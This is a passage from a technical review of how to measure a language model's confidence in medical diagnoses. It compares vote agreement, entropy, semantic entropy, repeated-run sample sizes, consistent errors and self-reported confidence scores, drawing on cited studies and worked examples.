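The cut-off for entailment varies too. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) requires a specialised model to give entailment a probability of at least 0.7 in both directions. One method that Ren and colleagues tested requires only that entailment be more probable than contradiction in both directions. The two Lyme answers do not contradict each other, so they are more likely to be grouped together under the looser rule. So are "infection" and "Lyme disease", which a doctor would want to keep separate.

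Embeddings avoid the decision altogether. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ren and colleagues average it over all pairs of answers:

similarity = Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) / [*K*(*K* − 1)]

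where *e*ᵢ is the vector of answer *i*. There are no groups and therefore no vote, so the researcher needs another way to choose the final answer, such as taking the one nearest the average of all the vectors.

The average similarity is hard to interpret as a confidence. Suppose two answers with the same diagnosis have a similarity of 0.95 and two different heart diseases have 0.80. The 7, 3 and 1 answers in the Lyme example make 55 pairs, 24 of them within a group, and their average similarity is 0.87. Eleven identical diagnoses would score 0.95 and eleven different ones 0.80, so the score varies by only 0.15 between full agreement and none. This compression may preserve the ranking, but a user who takes 0.80 for 80% confidence will be badly misled. An embedding model may also place "hypothyroidism" close to its opposite, "hyperthyroidism", and "Pompe disease" at some distance from its synonym,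 "acid maltase deficiency". Ren and colleagues also tested a measure of overlapping word sequences, which cannot recognise synonyms that share no words.

### Vote share and entropy

The share of the largest group ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, illustrate this with ten possible answers. In one case the top two get 50% and 49% of the votes, and in the other the top answer gets 50% while the other nine share the rest equally. Agreement is 0.50 both times. Entropy takes all the answers into account:

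*H* = −Σ *p*ᵍ log₂ *p*ᵍ

where *p*ᵍ is the share of runs in group *g*. It is 0 bits when every run agrees and log₂ *K* when every run differs, which for 11 runs is 3.46 bits. The Lyme example has 1.87 bits before grouping and 1.24 after.

Entropy uses all the groups, so mistakes in forming the small ones affect it. In a case from Ren and colleagues, 10 of 15 answers for a patient with stomach pain, nausea and slight fever were appendicitis, 3 were acute gastroenteritis and 2 were viral gastroenteritis. Merging the last two groups leaves agreement at 10/15 but lowers the entropy from 1.24 to 0.92 bits.

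To get a confidence between 0 and 1, researchers divide the entropy by a maximum and subtract the result from 1, but they use different maximums. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, use the logarithm of the number of answer options, of which there were five. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the logarithm of the number of samples and skips the subtraction, so its score measures uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues use the logarithm of the number of distinct answers the model gave. They also propose a simpler score, the share of the most common answer minus the share of the second most common answer. The table applies these scores to two sets of five answers.

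| Score | A A A B B | A A A B C |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top share minus second share | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| 1 − entropy / log₂ 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 1 − entropy / log₂ (distinct answers) | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Han and colleagues regard the first set as more coherent, and their score ranks it higher. Subtracting the runner-up's share reverses the order, because A has a larger lead in the second set. Dividing by the number of distinct answers also reverses it, but this is harder to defend because an even split between two diagnoses and eleven different diagnoses both score 0. Unanimous answers make that formula divide zero by zero, so a program must set their score to 1 as a special case.

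Farquhar and colleagues define semantic entropy as the entropy over groups of equivalent answers. The full version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group, adjusted for length, and rescales the sums to total 1. The discrete version instead uses the share of runs that fall in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. The team developed it because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the full version.

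Interpreting a published entropy requires knowing the base of its logarithm. Wienholt and colleagues use base 10, so 15 different answers score 1.18 and the Lyme example scores 0.37 instead of 1.24. They had a model answer each radiology question 15 times and rejected questions with an entropy above 0.6 or, more strictly, above 0.3. The stricter threshold accepts a question on which the answers split 9 to 6, which scores 0.29, but rejects one on which 12 answers agree and the other three all differ, which scores 0.31. A doctor would probably prefer the second result, because its leading answer has much more support.

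Entropy also doesn't select an answer, so both teams took theirs from a separate run at a temperature of 0.1. It can also mislead when each run lists several candidates. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* pools the diagnoses from all the lists and divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of groups. If every run returned the same three diagnoses, each would make up a third of the pool and the score would be 1, which indicates maximum uncertainty, even though the runs agreed perfectly.

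These differences have mattered less in practice than they might have. In the ultrasound study, agreement and normalised entropy had AUROCs within 0.015 of each other for all four models. Entropy was better calibrated for all four, which Han and colleagues attribute to the information in the minority answers. Part of the advantage may arise simply because the entropy score can be lower than the share of runs that agree. When 19 of 20 runs agree, for example, the share is 0.95 and the entropy score is 0.88. For an overconfident model, almost any lower score is closer to the truth. Lyu and colleagues found that the best measure on non-medical reasoning problems depended on the model, though for GPT-4 the three measures had Brier scores between 0.114 and 0.119.

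### What the share estimates

As the number of runs grows, agreement approaches the probability that the model gives its most frequent diagnosis under one particular prompt and temperature, and both of these conditions matter. Ren and colleagues added paraphrases of one or two exchanges to consultations from DDXPlus, so Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, received no new information about the patient. Across three versions of each case, the standard deviation of the model's agreement averaged 24% of the mean.

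Temperature has a more predictable effect. Suppose that one token decides the diagnosis and the three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so agreement over many runs would rise from 0.60 to 0.78 although the model itself would be unchanged. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Farquhar and colleagues drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. At a temperature of 1, this would remove the third diagnosis in the example and raise agreement from 0.60 to 0.67. They did not find semantic entropy particularly sensitive to such settings, but a threshold that a hospital chooses at one temperature may be wrong at another.

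The studies used different temperatures. Lyu and colleagues used 0.4, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* used 0.7, and Kotelanski and colleagues and Wienholt and colleagues used 1.0. Users could not change the temperature of the reasoning models that Han and colleagues tested. Much higher values tend to produce disorganised text. Text can still vary between runs at very low values, and *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found substantial variation at 0.2. However, the wording can vary while the diagnosis stays the same, and a low temperature can leave too little variation in diagnosis to measure.

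With few runs, the estimate is rough. If *a* is the agreement, its standard error is approximately

√[*a*(1 − *a*)/*K*]

which for 7 of 11 runs is just under 0.15. The 95% interval extends from about 0.35 to 0.85, and halving its width would take about 44 runs. Even the identity of the favourite is uncertain. If the model were equally likely to say Lyme disease and sarcoidosis, ten runs between them would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. *CITE* (2026), which develops a statistical test to certify a model's most common answer, uses budgets of 64 to 1,024 runs per problem, including for an emergency triage task.

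Small samples also make the model look too confident on both scores. If a model gives each of five diagnoses with a probability of 0.2, the most common one still appears in at least 3 of 11 runs, so measured agreement is at least 0.27. Measured entropy is too low because a small sample misses some of the rarer diagnoses. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ten-sample entropy estimates with a reference based on 100 samples and found them too low.

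They corrected it with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from the number they have seen only once. Only giant cell myocarditis appears once in the Lyme example, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The standard ecological formula then raises the entropy from 1.24 to 1.46 bits. On biomedical questions, McCabe and colleagues' version cut the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8 across five models. Their estimate of how many distinct meanings the model could produce, seen and unseen, was also among the best signals of wrong answers, better than the entropy.

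### How many runs, and at what cost

Ranking patients by agreement takes fewer runs than measuring one patient's agreement precisely, because random errors in individual cases partly average out in the AUROC. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs on 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases and concluded that about 10 were enough. For Gemini-3-Pro, the correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.35 with five runs to just over 0.5 with 15, but for GPT-4o it was not significant at any number of runs tested. With only 94 cases, the study could not have detected a small benefit from using more than 10 runs.

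Other studies support similar sample counts. Lyu and colleagues found notable gains in calibration with only three to five samples, and Farquhar and colleagues chose ten. Some medical researchers have used 15 because earlier work on detecting fabricated text found that gains leveled off beyond that number. Free-text diagnoses may need more samples than these multiple-choice cases because there are more possible answers that a small sample could miss.

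A comparison should use the same number of samples per question for every model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* took 20 samples per question from most models but five from DeepSeek-V3.2 and three from DeepSeek-R1. With so few samples, a model can look much more confident than it is. A model that gives its most common answer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of giving that answer in all of three runs, but a 1% chance of giving it in all of 20.

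Han and colleagues also recorded the average cost per case:

| Model | Seconds, 1 run | Seconds, 10 runs | Seconds, 20 runs | Tokens, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 59 | 118 | 86,877 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 29 | 288 | 750 | 110,344 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55 | 544 | 1,104 | 178,114 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 948 | 1,768 | 127,879 |

The times for twenty runs of GPT-5 added up to almost half an hour. The runs are independent, so a hospital could start them together and wait only for the slowest, though this would use the same number of tokens. The wait would sometimes still be long, because 5 of the 1,880 calls to GPT-5 took more than 500 seconds. At that rate, about one case in 20 would include such a call.

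Stopping early saves fewer runs when the goal is to measure agreement than when it is only to find the majority answer. If the first six of 11 runs give the same answer, the remaining five cannot change the majority, but final agreement could still be anywhere from 6/11 to 11/11. A program that measures agreement could stop once its estimate is precise enough, but it would then finish quickly on clear cases and need the most runs on doubtful ones.

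More runs give a better estimate of how likely the model is to give a diagnosis, but that probability may have little to do with what the patient has. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between runs. In their example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Repeating the question exposes this error because the answers differ. If a model instead gives the same wrong diagnosis with a probability of 0.9, eleven runs will all agree on it 31% of the time, and a thousand runs will only estimate that probability more precisely.

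## When the model repeats the same wrong diagnosis

Suppose GPT-4 had answered infantile botulism on all 11 runs for the newborn who had Pompe disease. Agreement would be 11/11, and a doctor who checked only low-agreement cases would skip this patient. A wrong answer that the model gives on all or nearly all runs is a consistent error.

### A unanimous vote for the wrong answer

AUROC compares each correct diagnosis with each wrong one and counts a tie as half. If every wrong diagnosis has an agreement of 1, a correct diagnosis with an agreement of 1 ties with all of them, and a correct diagnosis with less agreement ranks below all of them. AUROC is then half the share of correct diagnoses that are unanimous. If 80% of them are unanimous, AUROC is 0.40, and it cannot exceed 0.5 however many runs the researcher uses.

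Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this on science and trivia questions. They took each model's answer at a temperature of 0, drew 15 more at 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as a consistent error only if all 16 had the same meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied between runs, but 0.46 when they were consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and from 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. Signals computed without votes also did worse on consistent errors, but by less. For the same model and questions, the AUROC of average token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63 and that of P(True) from 0.76 to 0.63.

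A real test contains both kinds of error, and its AUROC is a weighted average of the two:

AUROC = *s* × AUROC(consistent errors) + (1 − *s*) × AUROC(other errors)

where *s* is the share of errors that are consistent. With the values for Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC would be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were consistent, 0.67 if half were, and 0.57 if three quarters were. The same signal can therefore look useful on one set of cases and nearly useless on another, depending on the kind of mistakes the model makes there.

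Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Errors that varied between runs fell sharply as models grew, but the number of consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The larger models made fewer errors overall, but voting could reveal a smaller share of them.

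Taking a majority vote over more samples can lower the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A single run is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote over 64 runs is right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of 198 hard science questions for one small model and 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly because voting greatly improved accuracy on a few questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

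### Why a model would repeat a misdiagnosis

Ren and colleagues propose a cause specific to medicine. They argue that flu, a cold and pneumonia should be about equally likely when a patient reports only a fever, so repeated answers should vary and agreement should be low. But a model that has overfitted to frequent conditions answers "flu" almost every time, so its agreement is high even though the diagnosis is uncertain.

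This problem can also arise when the three diseases are not equally likely. Suppose half of such patients have flu and a quarter have each of the other two. A model that always answers flu is right for 50% of patients, while one that picks diseases at random in those proportions is right for only 37.5%. Always answering flu is therefore better if the model answers once, but it gives an agreement of 1 for every patient, including the half who have something else. Agreement would match the real uncertainty only if the model varied its answers in proportion to the probabilities of the diseases.

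Ren and colleagues illustrate this mechanism with one example but do not test it separately. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related failure that psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar cue triggers a habitual solution and blocks a better one. They built 5,383 pairs of cases from DDXPlus. The first case in each pair is a typical presentation of a disease. The second keeps most of the text but replaces the findings that distinguish this disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96% of them valid.

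Leading models diagnosed the typical cases well but often gave the same diagnosis for the altered ones. GPT-5 completely ignored the changed findings in more than 35% of its errors. Where it did mention them, Chen and colleagues attributed 43% of the errors to too little analysis and 22% to reasoning that explained the findings away. These results show that models keep a familiar diagnosis when the evidence has changed, but the scores use one diagnosis per case, so they don't measure how often a model would do this across repeated runs.

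### Agreement on questions with a misleading cue

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, repeated their model runs. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to a wrong answer. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which raises the risk of bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible on a question of this kind. About half the questions include an option to seek more information, which is sometimes the right choice.

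Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best four models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, got between 48% and 52%. Kim and colleagues measured the models' confidence by agreement and by entropy across 15 runs per question. Even these four models were overconfident by both measures, and smaller models were more so. The models did much better, in accuracy and in Brier score, on 254 ordinary clinical knowledge questions. Agreement was therefore less reliable on the unusual cases, where a doctor would most want a warning.

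The way Kim and colleagues produced the 15 runs may have exaggerated the overconfidence. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, and a low temperature raises agreement. They varied the runs by changing the patient's age by up to 10 days. The comparison also covers only calibration, because they reported no AUROC.

Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently correct" on nine and "confidently incorrect" on eight. A question counted as "confidently incorrect" if at most 4 of the 15 runs were correct, even if the wrong answers were spread over several options, so the model did not necessarily repeat the same wrong answer on those eight. The models tested are also about two years old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models would score.

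### How much agreement reveals on medical questions

In a larger study, *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination directly for seven open-weight models on five medical datasets. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the entropy of those answers as the signal. They also calculated how much accuracy would rise if the model declined to answer the half of the questions with the highest entropy.

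| Dataset | Task | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy gained by abstaining on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where emergency patients went next | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

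Every AUROC was above chance, and every accuracy gain was larger than the gain from abstaining on the same number of questions at random. But the emergency-department result is poor in practice, because a hospital would have to send half of its patients to a doctor for a separate decision, and accuracy on the rest would rise by only 4.3 percentage points.

The vote counts explain much of the difference between datasets. On LongHealth, average agreement was 0.94 for correct answers and 0.77 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.17. On the emergency data, it was 0.83 and 0.79, a gap of only 0.04, because the models repeated their correct answers less often and their wrong answers slightly more often. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that agreement detects arbitrary errors but misses reproducible ones.

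The highest achievable AUROC may also be lower on the emergency task, because whether a patient was admitted or sent home can depend on facts that the notes omit, such as how many beds were free. When two patients have identical notes but different outcomes, no signal computed from the notes can separate the correct answer from the wrong one. A low AUROC on this task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds a false medical belief. None of the four tasks tests diagnosis, so the results establish the pattern for medical questions more broadly.

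Taking a majority vote over the same ten samples barely helped, changing accuracy by 0.15 points. Eryılmaz and colleagues also compared 12 prompting techniques, including several that make the model check its answer repeatedly. In 176 comparisons with a baseline, the techniques did significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54, and the best one added 2.9 points. Disagreement among the samples was more useful than the vote, and the team recommends using it "as a triage filter, never as a certificate of correctness".

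*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* reports a similar result in radiology. A radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on them. When 34 models answered 200 questions without reference material, their average confidence, calculated from the entropy of their repeated answers, was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on these high-risk errors. High-risk errors made up 12% of all answers, and two thirds of them (8% of all answers) had a confidence of at least 80%.

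More accurate models were more confident in their wrong answers, by an average of 0.4 points for each extra percentage point of accuracy. This trend combines different models and different kinds of reference material, so it doesn't show that training a given model to be more accurate would make its mistakes more consistent. But it gives hospitals no reason to assume that a more accurate model's remaining errors will be easier to spot.

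### Agreement on a letter

Outside medicine, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports high agreement on wrong answers. For the study, 53 students in a graduate computer science course each sampled models 50 times per question. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of the question results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results (95% interval, 40% to 56%).

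That error rate is only four points lower than the 52% for all of GPT-4.1's majority answers, even though the threshold removed almost a quarter of them. The threshold worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when students asked it for a chain of thought. Accepting only the 59% of results above the threshold lowered its error rate from 42% to 28%. How well high agreement predicts a correct diagnosis therefore depends on the model, and a hospital cannot transfer a threshold from one model to another without testing it.

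Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their scientific content. A model can favour a letter because of its place in the list, and if it does so on every run, its votes will agree. In the paper, Kaihua Ding tested for this by sampling 48 questions 50 times each with the options in their original order, and again in two random orders. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the order changed, and GPT-4.1's fell from 0.46 to 0.39. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever answer it held.

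With 48 questions, the intervals for these accuracies overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Shuffling the options between runs and counting votes by content rather than by letter is still a simple precaution, because a bias toward one letter then produces disagreement. Free-text diagnoses avoid this bias, but they can still be biased toward common diseases.

The student data are also weak because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with one recorded version of each model, 48 questions and 20 samples. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than GPT-4.1-mini (0.89 against 0.82), but both had an accuracy of 0.48. This supports the finding that higher agreement brought no extra accuracy, but the repeat was too small to confirm that the larger model's agreement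 was a worse signal. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, so a unanimous "error" on those questions may be the model's best answer.

### Does reasoning make errors more alike?

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and Ding did not study how reasoning changes agreement. Althoubi studied this with Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Using one model avoids the differences in size and training data that usually exist between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. He compared the two modes in versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, keeping everything else the same, and ran each question eight times.

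His measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question are identical:

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. Suppose six of eight runs misdiagnose a patient. If five of them give botulism and one gives a congenital myopathy, the index is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5) = 0.67. If three give each diagnosis, it is (3 × 2 + 3 × 2)/30 = 0.40. Six different wrong diagnoses score 0, and six identical ones score 1. The index leaves out the correct runs, so it measures how concentrated the errors are and not how many there are.

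The table gives the average index for questions with at least two wrong answers. The first three tests contain mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA offers four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, offers ten.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
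| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. The intervals for individual comparisons are wide, and several include no change, so the evidence is the consistent direction across comparisons. The index also rose when Althoubi compared only questions on which both modes produced at least two wrong answers. This restriction addresses the possibility that reasoning solves the easier questions, leaving only hard ones on which the model might repeat itself anyway. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and the index rose in all nine, typically by 0.12. The tenth, AMC with the larger model, has the biggest increase in the table but only seven qualifying questions. Option position cannot explain the difference either, because the same model saw the same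 options in both modes.

A likely explanation is that a long chain of thought corrects slips that would have made the answers differ, but does not correct a misunderstanding that recurs across attempts. Althoubi's experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because it compares only the final answers, not the steps that led to them.

Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. But a larger share of the remaining errors were unanimous, which reduces the benefit for a doctor who trusts unanimous answers. Suppose reasoning cuts misdiagnoses among 100 patients from 30 to 15 but raises the share that are unanimous from 20% to 40%. The doctor would miss six unanimous errors in either case, even though the model would be more accurate overall.

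Agreement also remained far better than chance on average, though it was slightly less informative with reasoning switched on. On the four tests other than MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without for the smaller model, and 0.83 and 0.89 for the larger one. But agreement did better without reasoning on only three of the five tests.

Nobody has yet shown that reasoning concentrates errors in diagnosis. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the nearest medical comparison, also switched reasoning on and off in Qwen models. On two sets of medical questions, reasoning made the models slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to decline to answer. This is consistent with more concentrated answers, but the study did not measure whether the models repeated the same wrong answers. Reasoning could also affect diagnosis differently from mathematics. A longer chain of thought might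 include a finding that rules out flu, or it might add more reasons for choosing flu. Repeating Althoubi's experiment on free-text cases would show which happens more often.

### Checking with a second model

A second model could expose a model's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts from a model's internal values whether an answer is correct. For Llama-3.1-8B's consistent errors on science questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.79 with that model's own values and 0.87 when a second model's values were added. A large second model from a different developer helped most. Asking the same model to evaluate its own work is less promising. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and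 Hitzig, 2026) found that models whose evaluations more often matched their earlier outputs also repeated more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes.

However, models from different companies share some errors. In a small comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 14 of the same science questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong option. This is consistent with the 9.6%, which includes questions that the second model answered correctly. But when two models are both wrong, they may well agree, especially if there are only three wrong options.

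The radiology study found shared errors in medicine too. It combined models in groups of three, and on 5.9% of the questions all three chose the same wrong option. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the 34 models made a high-risk error. Better information about the case helped much more than extra votes. When the models received a short explanation by a clinician, high-confidence, high-risk errors fell from 8.0% of answers to 1.6%. The clinician wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers, so this is an upper limit on what reference material could achieve. The explanations did little to make the remaining high-risk errors look doubtful, as the models' average confidence in them was still 85.4%.

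## Asking the model how confident it is

A model that gives the same wrong diagnosis on every run might still rate that diagnosis as doubtful when asked how confident it is. Asking also takes little compute, and a doctor can read the stated confidence without any calculation.

### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence number in the same reply. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) used this format for 500 MedMCQA questions. A possible weakness is that the model generates the number after text that already commits it to an answer.

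The researcher can also ask about confidence in a new session, showing the model the case and the proposed diagnosis and asking how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, call this self-probing and compare it with other prompts on non-medical questions. They reason that people often spot mistakes more easily in someone else's answer than in their own. The model has no record of the first session, so the prompt determines whose answer the diagnosis appears to be, which can affect the stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that a chat model gives its own answer a higher confidence than the same answer attributed to the user.

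A user can also ask the model for several candidate diagnoses with a probability for each. For the newborn with Pompe disease, a model might give congenital myopathy 50%, Pompe disease 30% and botulism 20%. Listing alternatives may keep the model from giving its top diagnosis too high a probability, but the list can omit the right diagnosis. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that read medical images, scales the probabilities of four candidates to add up to 100%, even if all four are wrong. Several open models put much of their probability on unacceptable diagnoses even when their lists included a plausible one.

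Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), which replaces the percentage with a true-or-false question. The prompt shows the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and stops just before the reply. The researcher then reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = *p*(true) / [*p*(true) + *p*(false)]

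If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.54 and "false" 0.06, P(True) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. The method therefore needs access to token probabilities, even though the question is about the answer as a whole and not its wording.

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. That version also uses agreement, because the prompt shows which answers recur.

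P(True) is not reliable across models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested a similar check on five small open models. On hard school science questions, its AUROC was 0.89 for Qwen-7B but 0.46 for a DeepSeek model of similar size. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.36 for TinyLlama, meaning wrong answers tended to get higher scores than correct ones.

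Finally, a researcher can collect several ratings and average them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tried this with Qwen3-32B on four non-medical tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The average AUROC was 0.661 for a single rating and 0.678 for the mean of four. Asking once for the two best guesses raised it to 0.689 and used about a third of the compute needed for four ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that no format was best in every case. Self-probing was the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

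### "Percent chance" and "uncertainty"

The medical studies have the model rate different things. In 2023, Kotelanski and colleagues used a "percent chance" prompt that gave GPT-4 the diagnosis and the case but not its earlier reasoning, so it could not simply endorse that reasoning.

By 2024, other medical researchers were asking the model to rate the "uncertainty" of its answer. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) reused this wording in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. The model takes the role of an experienced physician and gives a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

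This prompt asks for uncertainty on a scale where a high number means certainty, so a model that followed only the first half of the instruction would reverse its scores. The low end of the scale is also unclear. For a blind guess among four options, the correct reply to a "percent chance" prompt is 25, but 0 is reasonable if the scale runs from uncertain to certain. Boie and colleagues divide the score by 100 and treat it as a probability, so some of the calibration error they measure could come from the prompt. The prompt would lower AUROC only if it led the model to reverse its scores.

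### Why so many replies are 95

Models use only a small part of the confidence scale, however the question is worded. Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidence scores fell between 80 and 100, typically in multiples of five, and suggested that models imitate the way people talk about confidence.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions and answered 85% of those correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

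Clustering creates ties, and a tie counts as only half a point in AUROC. Suppose a model makes five correct and five wrong diagnoses, which gives 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong diagnosis. The table shows how AUROC changes if the model uses many confidence values, only two, or only one.

| Values used | Confidence in correct diagnoses | Confidence in wrong diagnoses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
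| Many | 97, 96, 94, 91, 88 | 95, 92, 89, 86, 78 | 0.76 |
| 95 and 85 | 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95, 85, 85 | 0.70 |
| 95 only | 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 0.50 |

In the second row, each correct diagnosis ranks above two wrong ones and ties with three, so it scores 3.5 out of 5. The loss matters to a doctor who has time to check only four patients, even though it looks small. With many confidence values, the four patients with the lowest values include three of the five errors. With only two values, the doctor finds two errors at 85 and then has no indication of which of the eight patients at 95 to check next.

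The case in the bottom row occurs in practice. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through arithmetic problems, it got 93.6% right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence scores were no help in identifying errors. Similarly, in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for fractures in children's wrist X-rays and gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

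Breaking the ties helps only modestly. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each confidence figure the model wrote with an average over the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.7 and 8 with 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.2, the confidence becomes 87 + 4 = 91. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28% of the reviews instead of 40%. But average AUROC over the four tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the weakness came from how the model ranked its answers rather than from the ties.

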